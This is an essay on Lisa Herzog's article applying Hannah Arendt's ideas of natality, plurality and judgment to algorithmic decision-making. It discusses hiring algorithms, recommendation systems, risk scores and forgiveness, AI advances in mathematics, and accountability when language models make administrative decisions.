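# Lisa Herzog's Arendtian analysis of algorithmic decision-making

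## Herzog's article and the ideas it takes from Hannah Arendt

"Old Facts, New Beginnings: Thinking with Arendt about Algorithmic Decision-Making" is an article in political philosophy about what people lose when software makes decisions that they could have made together. Its author, Lisa Herzog, is professor of political philosophy at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands and has been dean of its philosophy faculty since January 2023. Her staff page, the University of Groningen's *L.M. (Lisa) Herzog, Prof*, lists a degree in economics from Munich, a doctorate in political theory from Oxford, and current work on subjects including workplace democracy and professional ethics. The article went online on 21 October 2021 and appeared in the Fall 2021 issue of The Review of Politics.

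Hannah Arendt had written for the same journal in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt*, she came to the United States in 1941, held posts at several American universities until her death in 1975, and is known chiefly for two books. *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) is about the Nazi and Stalinist regimes, and *The Human Condition* (1958) is about the basic kinds of human activity.

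In *Old Facts, New Beginnings*, Herzog (2021) contrasts algorithmic decisions with three of Arendt's concepts, plurality, natality and judgment. Natality, the human capacity to begin something new, is the source of the second half of the title. The three contrasts are connected by Herzog's fear that, as algorithms spread, people will less often meet as equals, exchange views and decide jointly. She calls such encounters "Arendtian practices". She accepts some use of algorithms and wants reasons for deciding where they belong.

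Many people had criticised algorithmic decisions before Herzog, mostly on grounds of ethics, justice and the rule of law. She cites Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2017) for the charge that these systems may harm marginalised groups most. She accepts much of this criticism, but writes that her own concerns would remain even if every problem of bias, discrimination and unfairness were solved. For example, if a program allocated shifts on a hospital ward with perfect fairness, a critic who cared only about fairness would have no objection. Herzog would still object, because the nurses would no longer sit down together to decide who works nights or to ask whether the ward needs so many night shifts.

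Herzog's approach requires more argument than a complaint about bias, which appeals to a standard that nearly everyone already accepts. She first has to show that deciding together is worth something apart from the quality of the resulting decisions. Theorists of deliberative democracy, who hold that political decisions should grow out of public discussion, could have supplied part of this argument. She turns to Arendt because Arendt adds human difference and the possibility of new beginnings.

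### What Herzog means by algorithmic decision-making

Herzog starts with the dictionary definition of an algorithm as a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. A recipe is an algorithm in this sense, since it turns somebody's past experience of cooking a dish into instructions that others can follow. She focuses on algorithms that run as software. Programmers have to translate these from natural into formal language, and a computer can then go through far more steps, on far more data, than any person could. Up to a certain level of complexity, a patient reader can still trace how each input changes the output.

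In machine learning, programmers no longer lay down all the steps. The program proceeds by trial and error and receives feedback on whether its answers were correct, so its makers may see it get better at finding horses in pictures without knowing how it does so. Herzog's main example is the spam filter, which she takes from Jenna Burrell's work on opacity in machine learning. A person recognizes spam by understanding what the sender wants, whereas the filter uses word frequencies, with "our", "click", "guarantee", "visit" and the stem "remov" at the top of the list. It sorts a fairly high share of emails correctly, even though nothing in the procedure depends on what the messages mean.

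The data can also cause problems. Records on women who change their names at marriage may contain more errors than records on men. A program that screens job applicants produces no information about how the people it rejected would have performed, so nobody can use such information to correct it. Herzog concludes that one has to examine the program together with the office, firm or agency that uses it.

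Her definition is broad. It covers both a classifier that nobody can interpret and an eligibility rule that a legislature wrote and a clerk typed into a database. Some of her later complaints, especially about opacity, fit the classifier much better than the rule. For reasons of scope, she leaves out the algorithms that shape public debate on social media.

### Labour, work and action

Arendt (1958), in *The Human Condition*, distinguishes three basic activities. Labour meets bodily needs and never ends, because people use up what it produces as they live. Work makes durable things, such as tables and houses, which form an artificial world that outlasts the people in it. Action is what people begin together through speech and deed, and it alone "goes on directly between men without the intermediary of things". Action therefore requires other people, whereas a carpenter can make a table alone.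 She says that a slaveholder who neither labours nor works still leads a human life, however unjust, but that a life without speech and action is dead to the world.

For Arendt, action presupposes plurality, the condition that people are equals and yet each distinct. People can understand one another because they are equals, but they would hardly need to talk if they were not also distinct, since a few signals for hunger or danger would do. Arendt separates "what" somebody is, the qualities and talents that others may share, from "who" somebody is, which appears only in speech and action and which that person may never see. She compares this "who" to the *daimon* of Greek religion, a spirit that looks over a person's shoulder and is visible only to those the person meets.

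People who act in this way also need something between them to talk about. Arendt calls it the common world and compares it to a table, which both connects and separates the people sitting around it. The world counts as real for them because they see the same object from different positions. If the table vanished, as in a trick at a séance, they would be left facing each other with nothing to connect them.

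Readers of Arendt tend to remember her for the concept of natality. She thought the fact that humans are born at least as important as the fact that they die, which philosophers had dwelt on. Each birth brings someone new into the world, and entering the human world by word and deed is "like a second birth". What a person begins does not follow from what went before. Arendt writes that the new always happens against the odds of statistical laws, a remark that is relevant to Herzog's later discussion of predictions from past data. The new thing need not be good. Arendt counts totalitarianism as an authentic new form of government, and she writes at length about the trouble with action, which is that people who start something can neither foresee where it will lead nor undo it. The only remedies she offers are promises and forgiveness.

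Arendt saw calculation and logical inference as a kind of brain power that resembles the body's labour power, so she classed the "giant computers" of the 1950s with all other machines, as substitutes for human labour. In her view, the fact that computers did this work better than people proved only that it had never been the highest human capacity. Herzog repeats the point in her conclusion, and it explains why she can concede a great deal to algorithms without feeling that she has given up anything important.

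### Judgment, and the dispute over who judges

Judgment is harder to define, because Arendt died before she could write "Judging", the planned last volume of *The Life of the Mind*. She left a title page with two epigraphs in her typewriter. Readers rely mainly on Arendt (1982), *Lectures on Kant's Political Philosophy*, her notes for a course she gave in 1970. Ronald Beiner edited them after her death and warned that nobody should mistake them for finished work.

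For Arendt, judging means assessing a particular case without a ready-made rule. For example, neither deduction nor induction can settle whether a colleague's blunt remark in a meeting was courageous or rude. Arendt takes the idea of an "enlarged mentality", the habit of thinking from other people's standpoints, from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment*, whose first part deals with beauty and taste. This habit requires training one's imagination "to go visiting". The person judging looks at the matter from where others stand, sets self-interest aside, and then thinks for herself. Arendt distinguishes this from a heightened empathy that reveals what others are thinking, because adopting their thoughts would merely exchange one set of prejudices for another. The more standpoints this person considers, the more general her view becomes. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Enlarged Thought in Arendt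 and Kant* (2016) explains that "general" here refers to the specific standpoints themselves, rather than to a concept such as "house" that covers many buildings.

Herzog also draws on Arendt's earlier essay "The Crisis in Culture" (1961), where Arendt calls judgment one of the fundamental abilities of humans as political beings because it lets them orient themselves in the common world. Arendt also speaks of "wooing" the agreement of others, which Herzog understands as trying to convince them openly, without manipulative tricks.

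The two texts do not obviously describe the same activity. The judge in the essay seems to stand in the middle of public life, while the judge in the lectures is mostly an onlooker, modeled on Kant, who admired the French Revolution from a distance and condemned the people who made it. Arendt sees in this a clash between the principle one acts on and the principle one judges by. She says that the general standpoint does not tell anyone how to act. *Re-thinking Judgment and Opinion as Political Speech in Hannah Arendt's Political Thought* accordingly ties the judgment of the lectures to a spectator who draws meaning from past events. Shmuel Lederman, whom Herzog cites as a dissenter, titled one of his articles "The Actor Does Not Judge".

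Herzog answers that the same people both act and look on. Someone busy all day can think over her actions at night, and an onlooker can step in when she has something to add. This is hard to dispute as an observation about people, but it is less secure as a reading of Arendt's lectures. Herzog needs that reading because the practices she wants to protect end in a decision, not just in an opinion about one. One passage gives her some support. Following Kant, Arendt says that someone with an enlarged mind compares her judgment with the possible rather than the actual judgments of others, which sounds solitary. But Arendt also says that nobody learns to think critically without "the testing that arises from contact with other people's thinking", so imagining others' judgments has to start from contact with real people.

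### Arendtian practices outside politics

Herzog combines these ideas in her account of an Arendtian practice, in which different people (plurality) exercise judgment together and may begin something new (natality). Her everyday examples are patient groups that press for changes in the health system, parents who meet because their children go to the same school, and colleagues who set out to discuss how to do their work and end up asking what it is for. Herzog values such encounters for their own sake, as a central part of human sociability, and also because democracy depends on habits that people acquire by managing common affairs together. She admits that many encounters fall short because unequal power often makes an exchange between equals difficult or impossible, particularly in wage labour.

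An Arendt scholar will object that this stretches the concept of action too far. Arendt placed action in politics and, on the face of it, excluded it from labour and work. In *The Human Condition*, the craftsman needs isolation, and when he meets others at the market, he shows them his products rather than himself. Arendt calls his way of life unpolitical, and she judges labour more harshly, calling it antipolitical. In her account, a gang of labourers moves as though it were one person, and its members are identical rather than equal in the way citizens are. Their fellowship is, for her, no different in kind from the pleasure of eating and drinking in company. Herzog points out that even the assembly-line factories Arendt had in mind contained canteens and changing rooms where people could talk, but on a strict reading of Arendt, a canteen is a very unlikely place to find action.

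Herzog draws her reply from other interpreters of Arendt. Seyla Benhabib had argued that judgment belongs to moral life as a whole, not only to politics. Patchen Markell rejects the "territorial" reading, in which labour, work and action each occupy a separate region of society. For him, a beginning depends on whether people take an event as irrevocable and therefore as a new point of departure, which can happen anywhere. Steven Klein, who addresses the economy directly, holds that Arendt feared the displacement of political questions by economic ones less than the loss of institutions in which people could debate economic questions. Herzog also takes from Linda Zerilli the idea that judging together builds a shared world, and this too need not be confined to parliament.

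Herzog draws on both Zerilli and Benhabib, who disagree about Arendtian judgment. In an essay in transversal, Zerilli criticizes Benhabib for treating it as a procedure for reaching agreement. If agreement were the aim, she asks, why would Arendt have gone to Kant's theory of taste when Aristotle's practical wisdom was closer to hand? Herzog does not settle the disagreement, but it matters for her because a practice that has to end in consensus differs from one in which people come to see the matter from several sides and may still vote against each other.

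Arendt's book contains more support for Herzog's argument than Herzog uses. Early in the book, Arendt writes that all human activities contain an element of action, and so of natality. Later she says that people inevitably show who they are even when they concentrate entirely on a material goal. Her pages on the labour movement are the most interesting. She writes that European workers produced one of the most glorious chapters of recent history between the revolutions of 1848 and the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and that the councils they set up were a new form of government. She insists that the impulse came from injustice and owed nothing to the activity of labouring. This is compatible with Herzog's view that people remain more than labourers at work and can do other things together there besides labour. Herzog does not claim that labour such as stacking shelves is itself action.

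Whether they do so is a question for sociology, and the evidence is thinner than the argument needs. In an ethnographic study of supermarket cashiers, Isabelle Ferreras found that the job has an expressive side beyond earning money. Lyn Spillman studied American business associations and found people making meaning together and forming collegial ties. Both findings count against the picture of the economy as a soulless machine, but neither shows equals deciding something jointly. A cashier may care a good deal about how she treats customers and still have no say in decisions, and the members of a trade association are not the people at the lower end of the hierarchy whom Herzog worries about most.

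The problem of control, as organisation research calls it, offers more promising support. Supervising people who do complicated tasks is expensive, so managers leave them some room to organise themselves, and colleagues sometimes use that room to question the goals of their work as well as the methods. This at least explains why shared judgment could survive in a hierarchy that was not designed for it, and why software that tracks every step might end it.

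Two features of the wider notion would probably have troubled Arendt. She held that action can be judged only by its greatness, because it breaks through what is commonly accepted, and a staff meeting or a parents' evening seldom does that. She also denied that action is a means to an end, whereas Herzog values these practices partly because they train democratic citizens. Herzog acknowledges that her reading may be more optimistic than Arendt was. She takes the components of the notion from Arendt, but the joint decision as the normal outcome, the everyday setting and the educational benefit are largely her own. Arendt might not have minded the borrowing, since Margaret Canovan's introduction to *The Human Condition* quotes her as saying that everybody is free to do what he pleases with a published book. Still, because of these differences, Herzog cannot rely on Arendt's authority to show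 that a ward meeting is valuable. Her argument depends much less on whether such a meeting is action in the strict sense than on whether the people in it have a real say.

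## Natality and decisions based on past data

In *Old Facts, New Beginnings*, Herzog calls algorithmic decision-making "diametrically opposed" to natality, the capacity to begin something new. She argues that machine learning relies on records of past events, so anyone who uses it has to assume that the correlations in those records will continue to hold. Decisions based on this assumption tend to repeat the pattern behind the records, while beginning something new means breaking with such a pattern. She quotes O'Neil, who wrote that big data processes "codify the past" and "do not invent the future".

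Herzog gives the example of a university degree. If people with a certain degree suited a job in the past, a firm that uses a hiring program assumes that the next applicants with that degree will too. Herzog accepts that learning from the past helps people avoid repeating mistakes, but she worries that it may leave no room for anything else. Her argument fits programs that learn from data much better than software that applies a written rule, although her definition covers both. For example, if a parliament gives carers a pension for the first time, the software that pays it out applies a new rule rather than repeating past decisions.

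These steps can lead to three separate complaints. The first is that old social patterns, including discrimination, continue. The second is that individuals cannot get away from their own records. The third is that a program that looks for the best way to reach a given goal will not come up with a different goal. Herzog argues for the first and third, and only hints at the second in some remarks on forgiveness. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, a bank could stop its program from turning down whole neighbourhoods and still refuse a woman of forty because she missed payments at nineteen.

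### How a hiring program repeats the past

An invented example shows how an old pattern can continue without prejudice or errors in the data. A firm has hired 90 people from university A, of whom 72 (80%) did well, and 10 from university B, of whom 6 (60%) did well. A program that ranks applicants by these rates gives every new place to A graduates. The firm then gathers more data on A but none on B, so the estimate for B stays at 60% however often the firm retrains the program. Ten cases are too few to rule out that B's graduates are just as good as A's. If the firm hired ten more people from B and nine did well, B's rate would rise to 75% (15 of 20).

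Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied what happens when a program is designed to try unfamiliar candidates. They used past applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science to compare two programs for choosing whom to interview. One picked the applicants who seemed most likely to get and accept an offer. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so that of two applicants with the same prediction it picked the one whose prediction was less certain. Both programs added the results of their choices to their training data. The 2024 version of the paper sets the bonus at 1.96 times the uncertainty, which amounts to ranking applicants by the top of a 95% range instead of the middle.

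A rough version of this rule changes the ranking in the invented firm:

| Group | Good hires | Success rate | Top of the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A | 72 of 90 | 80% | 88% |
| University B at the start | 6 of 10 | 60% | 90% |
| University B if nine of ten new hires do well | 15 of 20 | 75% | 94% |
| University B if five of ten new hires do well | 11 of 20 | 55% | 77% |

The program would begin with B, because 90% is higher than 88%. If nine of the ten new people did well, it would continue with B. If only five did, the places would go back to A, but the firm would still have learned from trying B.

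Of the applicants whom the company's recruiters chose to interview, 9.4% were Black or Hispanic. Li and colleagues found that the program without the bonus would have cut this share to 4.2%, while the program with the bonus would have raised it to 24.3%. The company hired 10% of the applicants its recruiters selected, compared with 32% for the program without the bonus and 27% for the program with it. The two programs' hiring rates are estimates, because the company never found out how the applicants it turned away would have done. The researchers inferred this from similar applicants who were interviewed. In the working paper, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) also simulated changes in the quality of applicants over time, and the program with the bonus learned about these changes more effectively.

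Herzog warns that algorithms may tie the present to the past "in a way that makes newness impossible". This is too strong for hiring. A program can depart from the pattern in its data, and here it would have departed much further than the recruiters did. But someone at the company has to want the bonus. The program without it had the higher hiring rate, so a manager who looks only at that rate would choose the program that repeats the past. Neither program can change the definition of success, which in this study meant that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it. If the company's managers favoured people like themselves, both programs would get better at finding such people.

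*Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), a doctoral thesis from the same month as Herzog's article, reaches a similar conclusion without drawing on Arendt. Birhane calls predictive models "inherently conservative". In the invented example, the estimate for B merely stays where it is, but in Birhane's cases the prediction helps to bring about what it predicts. For example, when a program forecasts crime in one district, police departments send more officers there, who then record more crime. Researchers call this "performative prediction". It strengthens the third step of Herzog's argument, because such a program can seem more and more accurate while it creates the pattern it reports.

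Birhane also holds that it is impossible in principle to predict a person's behaviour precisely, because people are never finished. She cites a study in which researchers used rich data to predict how children from vulnerable families would fare, and their best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. This is a good reason to distrust such predictions, but Herzog's argument does not depend on it. A hiring program only has to predict better than recruiters to be useful to a firm. And if it could predict perfectly who would fit the firm as it is, the firm would have even less reason to try anyone else.

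### Whether people do better

People also judge by the past. Li and colleagues quote a recruiter from an ethnographic study who loved anyone who played squash, and they cite research in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. At the company they studied, a recruiter's preference for an applicant was almost unrelated to that applicant's chance of getting the job. A recruiter who reads résumés this way is not obviously more open to new beginnings than a program.

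Herzog, however, compares algorithms with people who meet as equals and discuss what they are doing. A hiring committee can ask whether the firm has been looking for the wrong kind of person, even if most never do. Her argument is therefore much stronger when a program replaces such a committee than when it replaces a single overworked recruiter.

A defender of algorithms may also reply that engineers can correct the data and retrain the model. Herzog agrees that this can remove some biases against women or ethnic minorities. In the hiring example, however, retraining alone may not be enough, because the firm also has to change whom it hires to get different data. Herzog's main reply is that some situations call for an entirely new approach. Her example is drug addiction, which people treated as merely a medical problem until they began to consider addicts' social circumstances. In her view,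 no program could have started this change, because it required "human agency and political struggles".

This is convincing about the struggles, but less so about how such a change begins. A program with only medical records would have kept comparing treatments. But if somebody had added data on housing and work, an analysis might have shown that patients with a home relapsed less often, and that could have started the argument.

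In *What Might Hannah Arendt Make of Big Data?*, Brennan (2022) defends this kind of use, without citing Herzog. He relies on Arendt's late distinction between knowing, which aims at truth, and thinking, which asks what something means and unsettles fixed opinions. He argues that data can also unsettle opinions, so it can help people think and thereby contribute to natality. He considers big data morally neutral and holds that what matters is whether people use it thoughtfully.

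Brennan's example is the film *Moneyball*, in which the manager of a poor baseball team picks players by their statistics. The scouts had relied on hunches, such as taking the looks of a player's girlfriend as a sign of his ability, and the data gives a new chance to players they had overlooked. This is a fair answer to the complaint that algorithms always reproduce social patterns, but not to the complaint about goals, because the manager wants to win baseball games just as the scouts did. Brennan's examples from politics are more useful. He mentions writers who use big data to argue for a different economic system, so that the data becomes part of a debate about how people should live. As he says, people still do the interpreting and judging. His position is therefore compatible with Herzog's, as long as the data informs the discussion and does not replace it.

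### New means and new ends

The objection that machines already produce new things has become much stronger since 2021, when Herzog answered that AI music and art recombine familiar patterns and that the results are usually "mediocre versions of more of the same". In a footnote, she added that the real surprises may come from glitches, as when an online shop confuses what customers buy for themselves with what they buy as presents. She also discussed Watson, IBM's AI system, which could combine flavours into new recipes. Watson could not detect that the friends coming to dinner did not want to try anything unusual that evening, and that the host should order pizza and let them talk about their relationship troubles instead. Herzog attributed this to AI working only within a single domain, and concluded that algorithms might find new means but "cannot find new ends".

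Two of the claims behind this conclusion are now out of date. AI no longer stays within one domain. A general-purpose chatbot can write a recipe, debug a program and discuss a failing marriage in the same conversation. If the host mentions that the guests have just separated, the chatbot may well suggest pizza. The host usually still has to mention the separation, but this is a much smaller limitation than the one Herzog had in mind.

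The charge of mediocrity has held up less well. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by one of its models on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these problems have full solutions and another 27% have solutions in special cases. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, and most of the others prove or disprove a general statement. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) had described the leading systems as superhuman at solving open problems.

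If recombining what one has learned ruled out novelty, a good deal of human mathematics would not be new, and the same reasoning applies to the models. One of the October papers excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function from a region where nobody had been able to rule them out, and Leech and colleagues report that its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Mathematicians also reuse methods. Roman Sauer, responding in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. He called these solutions "deeply creative" and recalled the common saying that mathematicians only have a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

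The mathematics results are weaker evidence about ends. The model did not choose the list of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) pointed out in August that the greatest successes up to then had come from problems one man had posed in the middle of the twentieth century. A model does set itself smaller goals within a proof. Its solution to one famous problem about equations, for example, avoids the step where earlier attempts got stuck and relies on two other new results from the same release. However, the fact that people chose the problems shows only how they used the model, not that it could not have proposed good problems itself.

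Whether Herzog's claim about ends holds therefore depends on what she means by finding one. If she means suggesting a goal that nobody had considered, the claim is very hard to defend, because a nurse could ask a chatbot today what her ward might aim for besides shorter stays and get several sensible answers. But Herzog also says that natality has an intersubjective side and includes "the will to do something new". On this reading, a suggestion becomes a new end only when people take it up together and are prepared to answer for it. The nurses who decide to have fewer night shifts will have to work with the result and explain it to patients. A more capable model could improve their options without taking over that responsibility.

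Whether some future AI system could take part in such a decision is an open question. Herzog asks instead why anyone would want it to. She says that even if algorithms could write poems, the act of writing a poem and the human context around it often matter most. Some mathematicians now describe their own field similarly. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product. This view is easier to accept for poetry and pure mathematics than for medicine, because a patient who needs a new drug will not mind much who or what discovered it.

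The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI over the October release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026) mocked this complaint in *The Mathocalypse* by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan, "who asked *you* to prove all these bizarre new identities?" Arendt would probably have agreed with Aaronson, because a new beginning does not require permission. But the group has a point that Herzog would recognize, since people at one company decided which problems to give the model and when to publish the results, and those decisions affect a whole profession. Herzog's concern about acting with others applies to those decisions however brilliant the proofs are.

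### Forgiveness and the right to remain unfinished

Herzog mentions forgiveness only in passing, when she writes that algorithms "going wild" can be as unpredictable as human action, but without the remedies that Arendt saw in promises and forgiveness. Her remark is about the harm that software may do rather than the people whose data it processes, but it also suggests the question of how someone can begin again if a program bases its decisions on what they once did.

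Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann (2026) take up this question in their chapter *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*, which draws on Arendt but does not cite Herzog. They start from the fact that a prison sentence ends, but its record can keep affecting someone's chances of getting a job, a flat or a loan. AI makes this worse because it turns the record into predictions.

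Hegel wrote about a "hard heart" that treats a deed as the whole truth about the person who did it. Arendt said that without forgiveness our capacity to act would be "confined to one single deed", from whose consequences we could never recover. A risk score can combine these two dangers. An old conviction raises the score, the high score leads to closer supervision, and the supervision produces new records that seem to confirm the score.

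Better accuracy would not solve this, because the conviction really happened and the prediction may be correct on average. Brennan cites the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who makes a similar point about elections. Even if data could predict every vote correctly, a country would still need to hold the election, because voters must be able to change their minds.

Fenwick and colleagues propose a "right to remain unfinished". No criminal record, profile or computer model should have final authority over who a person is or may become. Four more specific rights would put this into practice:

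- **Limits on the weight of older records.** A conviction would normally count for less as time passes, and an institution that still relied on it would have to explain why.
- **Re-evaluation.** Someone could accept that the conviction and the original risk assessment were correct, and still ask for a new assessment in light of how they have lived since.
- **Reassessment of inferences.** A label such as "high risk" would last only for a fixed period, and a later score could not simply build on an earlier one without a check.
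- **Time limits on use.** The archive could keep the record, but officials could no longer use it for certain decisions.

Engineers can build a model in which a classification expires unless someone deliberately renews it, but nobody can make a human judge stop weighing what she remembers. A parole board that has read a shocking file may never forget it. On this point, the contrast between people and algorithms is the opposite of what Herzog's article would lead one to expect.

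Still, an expiry date is not quite what Arendt meant by forgiveness. In her account, people forgive what someone did "for the sake of who did it", so they must have that particular person in view. A classification that lapses after ten years lapses for everybody, including people no official has ever thought about. Fenwick and colleagues reply that a state can revise its judgments without feeling forgiveness. The right to re-evaluation does come closer to Arendt's idea, since somebody has to look at how the person has lived. Fenwick and colleagues offer no general formula for how long a classification should last, because offences and circumstances differ. How long a burglary should count against a job applicant is a question about ends, which a society has to answer before an engineer can write the date into a program.

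## Plurality, judgment and being reasoned with

Herzog illustrates plurality, the condition of people being equal yet distinct, with a chance meeting in a bookshop. Several book lovers start talking about a recent bestseller, recommend other novels to each other and decide to start a book club. One of them may go home with a kind of book she has never read before. In *Old Facts, New Beginnings*, Herzog contrasts this meeting with an online shop, where a program compares a customer's age, sex, location and past purchases with those of other customers. She says that customers appear there as "whats" and not as "whos". The shop has a list of their features, but nobody gets to know them by talking to them.

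Nobody had come to the bookshop to found a club. The idea came up because the readers could hear what a book meant to the person recommending it, which Herzog thinks purchase data can hardly capture. This contrast holds even though the program may well suggest a novel that the customer enjoys more. If, like the hiring program described earlier, it gives a bonus to uncertain choices, it may also suggest something unfamiliar.

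### Whether more data would help

Herzog argues that even a program with enough data to tailor its suggestions to each individual would only be using finer categories. It would still treat people as members of categories, and only of those it happens to record.

Both positions are partly right. With 33 yes-or-no features, a shop can distinguish about 8.6 billion profiles, more than the number of people alive, so a profile can easily fit just one customer. But a category with one member contains no information about how much she would like a novel she hasn't read, so the program has to use data about other people to predict that.

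Suppose the customer is called Anna. Ben, whose past ratings are very similar to hers, gave the novel five stars, and Carla, whose ratings are less similar, gave it two. If the program gives Ben a weight of 0.9 and Carla a weight of 0.6, it predicts that Anna will give the novel (0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 2) / 1.5 = 3.8 stars. Anna then rates fifty more books, and these ratings show that her taste is closer to Carla's. With weights of 0.3 for Ben and 0.9 for Carla, the prediction falls to 2.75. The new data made the prediction more personal by giving Carla's opinion more weight than Ben's, but the prediction is still an average of their opinions of the novel.

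*Self and others in algorithmic governmentality* (AI and Society, 2026) builds a broader argument on this point. "Algorithmic governmentality" is Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns's term for power that works through automated data analysis instead of norms that people have debated. Personalisation seems to adapt the world to one person, but the article points out that she is "understood" through the data of others. These others also disappear from her view, because the program averages and recombines their data until nobody could recognise them. Anna never learns that Ben loved the novel, so she cannot ask him why. The article also claims that people cannot become human subjects in the full sense in such a frictionless existence. This may be true of someone who meets others only through software, but most people who get recommendations online can still join a book club.

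Language models weaken one part of Herzog's reply. Anna can tell a chatbot that she stopped reading family novels after her brother died, and the chatbot can take this into account even though no programmer created a category for it. The other part does not depend on categories. Arendt wrote that who somebody is "confounds all efforts toward unequivocal verbal expression", and Ziarek quotes this passage in *Against Digital Worldlessness* to argue against the automated classification of people. If Arendt is right, however, a letter of reference fails in the same way as a data profile. A firm that reads applications on paper has not met the applicants either, so Herzog's argument is more convincing as a defence of meeting people than as a criticism of describing them with software.

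### Arguing with officials and gaming programs

Herzog also thinks algorithmic decisions lack what she calls "mutual visibility". Applicants often do not know what a company means by a "good employee", and the company has a reason to keep its criteria secret, because applicants who knew them could tailor their applications to them. She admits that secrecy and strategic behaviour are also common when people do the hiring. But an applicant can at least ask a person for an explanation, whereas a company may not understand its own program.

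Herzog attributes this opacity to business secrecy, most people's lack of coding knowledge and the complexity of the programs. Disclosure laws or simpler programs could reduce it, but they would not help a warehouse worker who knows why the software gave her the Sunday shift and cannot get anyone to reconsider the decision. Herzog also raises this problem, noting that the people whom algorithms affect often have no way to hold those who use them accountable.

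Judgment in Arendt's sense requires considering how others see a matter and trying to win their agreement. Herzog says it makes no sense to try to convince an algorithm. Someone who wants a different result is left with "the manipulative road" of guessing which inputs would produce it. She concludes that no common world arises where algorithms make decisions, because people do not interpret anything together there. In a footnote, she grants that financial markets, where traders and algorithms react to each other, might look like "world-making", but denies that this is a world in Arendt's sense.

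Herzog compares the algorithm with the rule-bound bureaucrat, who stands for what Arendt called "rule by nobody". In "Reflections on Violence" (The New York Review of Books, 1969), Arendt wrote that in a fully developed bureaucracy "there is nobody left with whom one could argue", and nobody to bring grievances to or put pressure on. She reasoned that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, rule by nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because no one is left who could answer. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022) explains how this can happen without a tyrant. Thousands of people do their assigned duties, and none is ultimately responsible for the result.

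Herzog thinks that arguing with an algorithm makes even less sense than arguing with such a bureaucrat. This is plausible, because a clerk who applies a bad rule may be embarrassed by it, mention it to her boss or look for an exception. But Arendt was describing offices full of people, so the problem is older than the software. Jun and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance and the Banality of Evil*, go further than Herzog and find features of totalitarian rule in algorithmic governance, such as the displacement of personal judgment and the reduction of persons to functional categories. A tax office in 1960 could have had the same features. Jun and Lee acknowledge that totalitarian regimes achieved these effects through terror, while technocratic ones rely on procedure. This difference matters far more than the resemblance to anyone who has to live under either kind of regime.

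Reviewing a book by the political theorist Josh Simons in Boston Review (2024), the philosopher Lily Hu asked whether algorithmic tools really differ politically from older ways of making decisions. Hu does not discuss Herzog, but the question applies to Herzog's analysis too. One of Simons's examples is a program that child welfare officials use in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible maltreatment, a call screener enters the details and the program calculates a risk score. The office has to take up cases with high scores and by default drops those with low ones. Caseworkers can override the score, but the office documents and reviews every override.

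Simons imagines the program displacing an empathetic caseworker who knows the context and has studied the history of racism in the welfare system. Hu finds this caseworker idealised, because real ones have good and bad days, low pay and biases. Hu also cites Dorothy Roberts, who describes American child welfare as "benevolent terror", in which caseworkers search family homes with the police and rarely get a warrant. Hu thinks the stakes of these decisions had always been this high and the program only made that visible.

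This objection to Herzog is serious because a mother under investigation never met the caseworker as an equal, so the program cannot have destroyed an Arendtian practice between them. Herzog can reply that she does not idealise the lone official. She concedes that officials may decide for irrelevant reasons, and says that a diverse group discussing a case face to face may often be the best alternative. But then her complaint is about unequal power in the office, which removing the software would not fix.

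A program may even give people more to argue about. An office can publish the score at which it takes up a case, and residents can demand a different one. They could hardly do this when each screener had a private sense of what was serious enough. Simons similarly says that machine learning forces institutions to make deliberate choices about goals they had left implicit. He also warns that it forces people to put their reasons in technical, quantitative terms, which would exclude many of the parents.

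### When a program can answer

Herzog's remark about convincing an algorithm is still true of a credit score, but no longer of every program that makes decisions, because a language model can respond to reasons people give it and revise its answer.

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit and a language model rejects her claim because her income is too high. She writes that the figure includes overtime she no longer works. The model responds that this matters and prompts her for a recent payslip. This is already better than the service at many offices staffed by people. Whether she gets the money depends on what the council allows the model to do. If it can only explain decisions, the conversation may be polite, but it can't change the refusal. If it can recalculate her claim, she may change the outcome by giving a good reason, which is different from gaming the system.

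Now suppose she thinks the rule itself is unfair because it counts her son's wages as an apprentice. The model may reply that her argument is convincing and even help her write to the council. But it cannot answer for a rule that the councillors adopted, and they may never read the conversation. Herzog quotes a passage in which Arendt asks people to hold themselves and everyone else "responsible and answerable" for what they think and teach. This demand for answerability is the part of Herzog's argument about judgment that holds up best now that programs can discuss reasons.

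Herzog leaves out the question of who is responsible for algorithmic systems, for reasons of scope. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) address it in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility dissipates when a bureaucracy uses AI systems whose moral status is disputed. They attribute these sinks to decisions about the design of both the technology and the institution, and deny that AI makes them inevitable. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, similarly argues that algorithmic governance changes the conditions under which people can exercise responsibility but does not eliminate that responsibility. If they are right, rule by nobody is avoidable. The council could name an official who has to defend each refusal and can overturn it. This official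 would also need enough time, because someone with four minutes per case will probably confirm the model's output.

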